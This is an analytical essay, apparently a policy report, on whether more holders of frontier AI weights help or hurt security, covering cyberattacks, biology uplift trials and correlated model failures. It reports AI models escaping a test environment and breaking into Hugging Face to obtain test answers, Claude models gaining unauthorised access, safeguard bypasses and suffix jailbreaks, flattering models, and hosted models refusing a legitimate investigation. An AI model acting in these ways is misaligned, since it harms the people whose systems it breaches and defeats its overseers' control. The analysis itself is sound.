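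Garfinkel and Dafoe's more hopeful result depends on defenders increasing their efforts along with attackers. Murphy and Stone doubt that trailing-edge organisations will do so in time. Companies tend to spend more on security only after an attack, and much of the harm falls on customers whose data the attackers steal rather than on the company.

Publishing weights would do little to help such an organisation directly. A firm that doesn't install free updates is unlikely to set up its own AI model and hire people to run it. It gains more when its suppliers use AI to make their products safer and then install the updates for it. Murphy and Stone note that some of the big companies' investment reaches users of Apple's devices or Google's servers in this way. But many firms also depend on software they wrote themselves, which no supplier will repair.

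Cheap open models seem more useful to these criminals, who already have the skill to use them and can attack thousands of organisations with the same set-up. Resold access to closed models could also lower their costs, although a developer that discovers the abuse can close the accounts.

Experts may share this pessimism about the near future. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Potter and colleagues and writes that early polling suggests a growing consensus that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term. Zhang doesn't give a sample size or say who the experts were, so the finding deserves little weight. The poll also predates Mythos Preview and Mozilla's work with it. Even if attackers have the advantage in the short term, Mozilla could still be right that defenders will win eventually.

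### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the system operated autonomously and took many thousands of actions over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered its public models.

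Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines, so the analysis also didn't send the stolen credentials outside the company.

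At that point Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack. It thought the attacker might have used an open model, or a hosted one with its safeguards defeated. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with their usual restrictions reduced. The models got out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

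An open model therefore helped defend against an attack that closed models carried out, though the attack was unrelated to anyone's decision to publish or withhold weights. Withholding weights stops strangers from running a model as they please, but a developer can still lose control of it during a test. The incident is a reason for caution about adding independent developers, since something similar would have more chances to happen if twenty companies ran such tests. It is also a reason for caution about publishing models with the same abilities, since the people who downloaded them could run careless tests of their own.

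The defenders' experience is the best evidence so far that having a copy of the weights can be better than controlled access. The July letter's signatories had claimed in general terms that openness helps defenders, and in this case a company under attack needed a model that no provider could restrict. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, but it reported this as a practical problem and said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

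A provider could fix much of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance and lifting some restrictions for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. However, a company in that programme would still have to send sensitive data to the provider, and Hugging Face would have been asking OpenAI for help against OpenAI's own models. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready to run before an attack begins. That is sensible for a company with good engineers and its own chips, but most of Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations have neither.

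GLM-5.2, a model some months old, was also good enough to help Hugging Face analyse the log, so the newest frontier model did not need to be open. Developers could perhaps give defenders much of this benefit even if they published models only after others had prepared for them, but it is unclear whether that would be enough against a stronger attacker.

### Why the attack figures can't settle the argument

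To know whether open weights have made people less safe, researchers would have to compare this autumn with one in which nobody had published them. Without open weights, some attackers would have bought resold access, and others would have given up. Nobody knows the real proportion, but if 70 of 100 attackers who used open models would otherwise have found another way, the open models account for at most 30 of the attacks.

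The benefits are even harder to count. A hospital usually notices a break-in and may report it, but when an attack fails because someone had already repaired the software, there is often nothing to report. Mozilla can say that it fixed 271 flaws, but not how many of them an attacker would have found and used. Counts of attacks therefore capture much of the harm that AI does and very little of the harm it prevents. Mosk's comparison of firms inside and outside Glasswing is a useful start, but it measures how many flaws the firms disclosed, not whether their customers suffered fewer break-ins.

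Investigators also seldom learn which model an attacker used. In the Hugging Face case, the victim couldn't tell, but the model's developer found out through its own investigation. Developers can't investigate the use of downloaded copies this way, so published cases probably undercount attacks with open models, even if investigators are equally suspicious of open and closed models.

Most of the attacks in these figures are crimes for money or information, and their number could double without making a catastrophe much more likely. A criminal who wants a ransom needs a victim who can still pay. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change what they want. The risk of catastrophe depends more on whether the few states or groups that want to cause mass harm can disrupt something that millions of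 people rely on.

No cyberattack of that kind has followed the spread of these models so far, but the eight months from April to December are a short time. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack were 10%, which would be terrible, there would be a 93% chance of seeing none in that period.

For this kind of risk, the most important organisations are probably the power companies, hospitals and software suppliers whose failure would hurt everyone else. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Some of these organisations now have early access to the best models. But Andrew Lohn points out, in a study cited by Murphy and Stone, that small providers of critical infrastructure often lack the money for good security. Those providers may be both the slowest to patch their systems and the ones whose failure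 would do the most harm.

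## Biology: what trials show and how long defence takes

Mozilla can send Firefox users a repaired version within hours, but nobody can protect people from a new virus that fast. Biology is therefore the field where new holders of frontier AI weights are most likely to create a danger they can't defend against.

Amodei claims that biology may be offence-dominant because a contagious pathogen spreads on its own after release, while health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time.

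But attackers also have slow physical work that a chatbot can't do for them. The claim therefore depends on how much AI helps people in a laboratory and how much of the response to an outbreak it can speed up.

### From a genetic sequence to a vaccinated public

Companies developed the first Covid vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine. The table follows Moderna's from 10 January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The last column is a judgement about the time better AI could save.

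| Stage | Finished | Time taken | What better AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 13 January 2020 | 3 days | Almost nothing is left to save |
| Make the first doses and prepare to test them on people | 16 March | 63 days | Some of the planning and checking |
| Run early human trials and prepare the large one | 27 July | 133 days | Paperwork, but not the wait to see how bodies respond |
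| Run the large trial until its first result | 16 November | 112 days | Very little |
| Win authorisation in the United States | 18 December | 32 days | Much of the analysis |
| Give half the world's people a first dose of any Covid vaccine | About November 2021 | 10 to 11 months | Some logistics, but not the building of factories |

If AI had designed the vaccine instantly and halved the time needed to prepare the first doses and complete the final review, it would have saved about 50 of the 343 days before authorisation. In the large trial, researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus in their ordinary lives, and a more capable model can't speed that up.

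The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants vaccines ready for authorisation within 100 days of a pathogen being sequenced. Its plan depends mostly on work done before an outbreak, such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping trial sites and factories ready. AI could help with the prototypes. GPT-5 made one common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient, according to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). But the 100 days end at authorisation, when most people would still be unvaccinated.

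An outbreak can grow enormously in that time. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others about five days later, roughly as the original strain of the COVID-19 virus did before people changed their behaviour. After 100 days, or twenty rounds of infection, a single case would lead to about 90 million (2.5^20) new infections in the twentieth round alone.

Treatments can arrive sooner if an existing drug happens to work. British researchers showed in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved the lives of some severely ill Covid patients. American regulators did not authorise Paxlovid, a pill designed for the new virus, until December 2021.

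### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of AI help, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work without human guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

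Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. So few finished that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group got further through 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

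Many people took this as evidence of "tacit knowledge", the practical skill learned by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give another explanation. With colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, they re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records for one task, in which 12 people in the AI group had succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 who had asked for the right materials, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on part. But only 29 had used the right materials and method, partly because the models gave wrong advice, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

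Nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the hands-on part anyway. Bad advice from models is a weaker protection than missing skill, because developers are fixing the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which compared five novices who had an OpenAI reasoning model with five who had only the internet. The AI group seemed to do somewhat better, but ten people are too few to show much.

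Trials like these are slow and expensive. The larger one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. If the best open models are about three months behind closed ones, as Raschka estimated, people can now download models more than a year newer than those in the trial. Its result is mildly reassuring about mid-2025 AI, but much less so about today's open models.

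### Planning at a desk

AI helps novices much more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

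The scores behind the multiple were low. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter article, gives them as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most of the AI-assisted answers were still wrong. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people may get more help as they learn to ask better questions.

Trials in which people plan an attack have given mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, in which access to a language model made no significant difference, and a later trial by Anthropic, in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. The two trials used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly the danger is growing.

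Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because someone with a biology degree already has the practical skills that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked and may need help with only a few steps. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even their best plans had flaws.

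*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which trained scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Anthropic noticed and blocked them. The scientists may not have intended harm, but if they had been running their own copies of a model, no provider could have noticed.

### What open models can already do

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains some of the most detailed public results on open models. It compares the company's own open model, Beam, with twelve others, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. On a test about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%. Expert biologists answering questions in their own specialities had a median score below 31%.

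The models differed more in how often they refused requests. Beam refused 65% of a set of high-risk biology requests, Muse Glimmer 77% and gpt-oss-120b 61%. None of the other ten refused more than 36%. People with the weights can often train refusals away, so even the highest of these rates reflects protection against people who don't try very hard. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces the set of requests, points out that strong safeguards on closed models provide little security if equally capable open models will answer.

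Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Each had five hours to plan how to recreate a past pandemic virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The company concluded that neither model gives novices meaningful help.

The trial is too weak to support that conclusion. It had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model adds. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. A typical score of zero is not very reassuring if one person in ten gets much further, because many thousands of people can download a model and the few who do unusually well matter most.

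Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as limited, partly because comparable open models already exist. That fairly describes Beam's marginal risk, but Beam is now part of the baseline that the next release will be compared with.

### Few attacks, and mostly failures

People who doubt the danger can point to history. As Alexander noted, the median attack by a non-state group killed nobody. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill, but killed nobody. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried several times in the early 1990s to kill people with biological weapons and failed, then turned to nerve gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States.

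This is evidence that such attacks are difficult and that few people attempt them. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because none of these attacks used anything that spreads easily from person to person. The sample is also very small. If each serious attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would still all fail 35% of the time.

Whether the record is still a good guide depends on why there have been so few successful biological attacks. If hardly anyone wants to cause a pandemic, a better model changes little, because it doesn't give people the motive. But if some people want to and lack the skill, AI could remove the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo is evidence for the second explanation, since it had money, time and the will to kill, but its biological attacks failed. The anthrax letters are also evidence for it, because the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American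 biodefence laboratory sent them. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard.

The yearly risk is roughly the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If there is one attempt every five years, with a 0.5% chance of success, the risk is 0.1% a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and makes each five times as likely to succeed, the risk rises to 1% a year. The record from before AI would be the same whether or not this increase happened.

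The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely. The smaller increase seems reasonable because human-caused outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which don't depend on novices learning new skills.

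A government with its own scientists gains less from a downloaded model than a lone attacker does, and restricting weights won't stop its bioweapons programme. In 1979, decades before such models existed, an accident at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 66 people. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that recommends keeping information and materials from lone attackers, but deterring states.

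### Defences that don't depend on who holds the weights

Someone who has dangerous information may still need to buy DNA, and suppliers can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. AI can weaken these checks by redesigning a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs that their developers had recently updated to catch redesigned sequences. Two reliably caught even short fragments of these sequences, and further upgrades improved the other two.

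Biology resembles Firefox in one respect, because a DNA supplier can update its screening software once and protect every later order. It is still unclear whether screening can keep up with attackers. In Reflection AI's simulation, Kimi K3 scored 46% on average for designs meant to get past screening, although nobody ordered any DNA or tested whether the designs would work. Screening also fails if an attacker can find one supplier that doesn't do it, so most countries need to require it by law. Gounder describes gaps in the American rules.

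Other defences start working after a release. Health agencies can detect a virus in sewage, sometimes before doctors notice anything unusual. In the earlier example, where each case leads to 2.5 more every five days, finding the outbreak 20 days sooner means facing about a fortieth as many new infections. Routine monitoring usually looks for known pathogens, so catching an engineered one also requires sequencing whatever is in the sample and looking for genetic material that shouldn't be there. AI could probably help with that analysis.

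Clean indoor air can slow an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it. Suppose, for illustration, that filters and better ventilation prevent 40% of infections. Each case then leads to 1.5 more instead of 2.5, and after 100 days the latest round has about 3,300 infections instead of 90 million. A vaccine ready by then would be extremely useful. If the vaccine took 343 days, as Moderna's did, cleaner air wouldn't be enough, because even the slower outbreak would have spread around the world. If good masks also prevented 40% of the remaining infections, each case would lead to only 0.9 more and the outbreak would die out without a vaccine.

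Filters, masks and sewage tests help against a virus whether its maker used an open model, a stolen one or none. A society with all three could tolerate many more holders of frontier weights than one with none. But publishing weights doesn't put any of these defences in place. Governments and building owners have to pay for filters, and more downloads of a model won't make them do so.

The best biological argument for wider access is that defenders need good models for research. They can often use one without having the weights. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes sponsored access to its life-sciences model for eligible university laboratories. But hosted models can hinder defenders, as they did at Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten complains that Claude Fable balks too readily at biology questions, and a vaccine laboratory that no provider has approved might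 have no usable model in an emergency. Developers could give such laboratories copies of the weights without publishing them.

Restriction won't last forever in biology either. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), coding agents rebuilt parts of some specialised biological AI tools from published descriptions, though they failed with the hardest one. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may therefore work for only months or a few years, while screening laws, air filters and vaccine factories mostly take years to put in place.

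## Whether many holders remove single points of failure

Even without an attacker, a fault in one widely used AI model could cause a disaster by harming everyone who depends on it. The signatories of the July letter expect more models to remove such single points of failure. How much this helps depends on whether the models fail for different reasons.

Suppose a hospital can switch between three AI providers, each of which is down 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year. If their failures are independent, all three are down together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is one in a million, or about 32 seconds a year. But if half of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud company that hosts all three, they are down together at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

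Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a formula for this. If a shared cause makes all *m* models fail with probability π, and each otherwise fails independently with probability *a*, the chance that they all fail is

π + (1 − π) × *a*^*m*

For the hospital, π and *a* are both about 0.5%. A second provider cuts the time without AI from 1% to just over 0.5%. A third cuts another 13 minutes a year, and a thousand more would cut only seconds. To reduce the time much further, the hospital has to find a provider that isn't affected by the shared cause of failure.

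Holding a copy of the weights protects against some shared causes of failure. Suppose a thousand hospitals all use one provider that is down 0.1% of the time. When it goes down, they all lose their AI at once. If each hospital instead runs its own copy, and each copy is down 2% of the time independently of the others, about 20 hospitals are without AI at any moment, and the total lost time is twenty times as high. But the chance that even 50 are down together is less than one in a million. For anyone worried about catastrophe, separate copies are probably better, because a hospital that loses its AI can send patients to a neighbour that still has it.

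Copies of one model held by different actors would still share its flaws, such as overlooking a dangerous combination of drugs. Models from independent developers should share fewer such flaws, though they may still share many.

### Nineteen days in June

The best real-world test of a provider's withdrawal came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

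Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

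Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, foreign Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software, were still waiting to regain access to it. Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July.

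Other models filled much of the gap. Fable 5's users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 within days (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog article, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to hundreds of models. Between the week of the order and the last week of June, Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6% and OpenAI's rose from 2.9% to 4.5%. Z.AI's rose from zero to 6.7%, but the zero seems to leave out an older Z.AI model, so the real gain was probably closer to five percentage points.

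These figures show that people could switch quickly, but not that the suspension made them do so. GLM-5.2 was new and cheap and would have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before Fable 5 came out, so about half of its later fall only reversed the gain from the launch. OpenRouter users can also change models unusually easily, whereas a hospital would want to test a replacement before using it in patient care.

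The suspension was also an easy test because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. Losing a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much harder. The substitutes also weren't necessarily as good. Shen reported that American models still had a significant lead, and Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

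A German hospital with its own copy of Fable 5 could have kept using it whatever the US government ordered. A German criminal with a copy could have done the same, which would have been a serious problem if the model really had been dangerous. The danger seems to have been small. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government did lift the order. Letting more actors hold copies would protect users from mistaken recalls, but it would also make justified recalls less effective.

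The government can also be a shared cause of failure. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the government asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 too, and OpenAI complied. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models separately, but both have to obey the same orders. Anthropic thought that applying the standard behind the order it received to every company would halt nearly all new releases. A bank that keeps a second American provider in reserve is therefore protected against an outage but perhaps not against an export control. A Chinese open-weight model would protect the bank against both, if the bank trusted it.

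### Different developers, similar mistakes

Researchers have tested whether models from different developers make different mistakes, mostly by giving them the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections of multiple-choice results. Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a collection from Hugging Face covers 349 models and 12,032 questions.

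When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer or basic design raised agreement by a few percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed.

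Counting developers can be misleading. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A customer who bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have known this from the companies' names.

They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picks a language model at random to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, an applicant would have a 0.75^20 chance, or about 0.3%, of getting no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable, but the firms' choices were clearly far from independent.

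Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at how similarity changes as models improve. This needs care, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure is based on

(*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

so zero means no more agreement than two independent models of the same accuracy would show. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes.

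Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging

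*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Three such models are therefore worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be worth 1.3. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so at 0.2 three people are worth 2.1. The human figure comes from other research, though, and some questions surprise everyone more than others do.

The value of redundancy depends most on how often every model fails at once. Chen measured this for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong. The best model got 16.4% wrong. If errors were independent, three models that good would all miss a given problem only 0.4% of the time. On hard programming problems, 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63.

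Chen also found that comparing models in pairs can make a large group look safer than it is. A standard calculation from the pairwise results predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, less than half the real figure. The prediction was exact for two models but became less accurate as the group grew. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the underestimate is worrying for anyone who relies on having many models for safety.

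Whether all the models failed on the same question depended heavily on its format. When 52 models took a test of 130 multiple-choice science questions, every question was answered correctly by at least one of them. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, and every model failed on 10 of them. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess correctly. People who use AI to run a hospital or defend a network rarely give it options to choose from, so the written answers are probably a better guide to whether models would fail together in practice.

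### Hard questions or shared blind spots

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* argues that this kind of evidence is less clear than it looks, since models may fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the apparent correlation in the Helm and Hugging Face results shrank, and some of it became slightly negative.

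But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide the correlation they were looking for. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When they ran the method on OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no correlation, although those models probably have a lot in common. The correlation appeared only when they added models from other developers for comparison. They conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

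If all of a hospital's models miss the same diagnosis, the patient suffers whether the case was hard or the models had learned the same mistake. The cause matters when the hospital decides what to do next. A very different model might avoid a mistake the others share, but a problem that is hard for every AI needs better AI or a human doctor.

None of these tests involved anything like a catastrophe, and models that make the same mistakes on a test might still misbehave in different ways. Real incidents provide a little evidence. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. So two companies that train their models separately had the same kind of failure. These few incidents can't establish how often this happens, but they are a reason not to assume that a second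 developer's AI will behave well when the first one's doesn't.

### Why everyone may choose the same model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. Their theory, as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), is that a shared algorithm can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than several less accurate but independent algorithms would.

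Suppose ten banks need a model to catch fraud. The best model misses 1% of frauds, and ten other models, all different, each miss 1.5%. Each bank loses less money with the best model and has no reason to accept more fraud to protect the other nine, so they all buy it. A thief who finds a trick that works on one bank can then rob all ten. If the banks used the ten different models instead, and those models' errors were independent, the same trick would have only a 1.5% chance of working at each of the other banks.

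Having more holders doesn't change the incentive to choose the top-scoring model. If a thousand banks could download any model they liked, most would probably download whichever scored highest in tests. Variety is possible, since many equally accurate models can give different answers about the same case, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that ordinary training often fails to produce it unless developers aim for it. Distillation reduces variety further, because a developer that trains on a rival's outputs may copy some of the rival's mistakes.

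Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that people worry too much about monoculture. They examine several objections, including the fear that one algorithm will shut the same people out of every opportunity, and conclude that the common objections fail and the others have some force but aren't decisive. They also warn against relying on a quick comparison with farming, where planting a single species increases the risk of losing the whole crop.

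That seems a fair warning about decisions such as hiring, where ten firms that all reject the same applicant usually hire someone else. It applies less well to infrastructure. If one power company's AI makes a bad decision, its neighbours can supply electricity while engineers repair the damage. But if every company's AI makes the same bad decision on the same day, no company has electricity to spare, and the comparison with farming seems about right.

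### More inspectors, and whether their fixes arrive

Supporters of many holders also expect outsiders to find flaws that developers miss. Amazon's researchers did this with Fable 5, but they didn't need the weights. They found the bypass by prompting the model, which any customer could have done. Amazon builds its own models, so this was also one developer inspecting another. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had tested each other's released models for bad behaviour, also without exchanging weights, and Anthropic found excessive flattery in most of the models it tested from both companies.

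Access to weights does help researchers find some flaws. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used open models to compute strings of apparent nonsense that, when added to the end of a harmful request, made a model answer it. Finding such strings efficiently requires knowing how each small change to the text would affect the model's output, which researchers can calculate directly from the weights. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, which showed that models from several independent developers shared this serious flaw.

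The companies blocked the published strings on their own services, though they couldn't stop the general method. Nobody could centrally block the strings on copies people had already downloaded, so each owner had to add a filter or move to a newer model.

To fix Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and all users got it when the model came back. Fable 5's users can't refuse the classifier, even though it also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. If they had held their own copies of the model, many honest programmers probably would have run it without the classifier.

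More inspection is therefore useful only if enough copies get the fix. The chance that a given flaw is repaired in any one copy is the chance that inspectors find it multiplied by the share of copies that then get the fix. If a closed model's inspectors find 60% of its flaws and the developer fixes every copy, that chance is 60%. If publishing the weights raises discovery to 90% but only half the copies are updated, it falls to 45%. At these discovery rates, publication does better only if more than two-thirds of the copies get the fix, and even then the remaining copies have a flaw that everyone can now read about.

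The share of copies that get fixed depends on whom the flaw hurts. If inspectors found that a model was secretly loyal to its developer, nearly every holder would want to replace it, and open weights might protect them very well. But if inspectors found a way to get the model to help with a pathogen, the holders most likely to use that method would keep the old copy.

Extra inspectors also add less if they all rely on the same AI tools, as in pooled searches for software flaws. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One grader, from Alibaba, gave a small model from its own family 71% and a more capable model from Meta 67%. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders also overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that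 they would have given too. A thousand universities that inspect a model using the same few AI systems could therefore all miss the same flaw.
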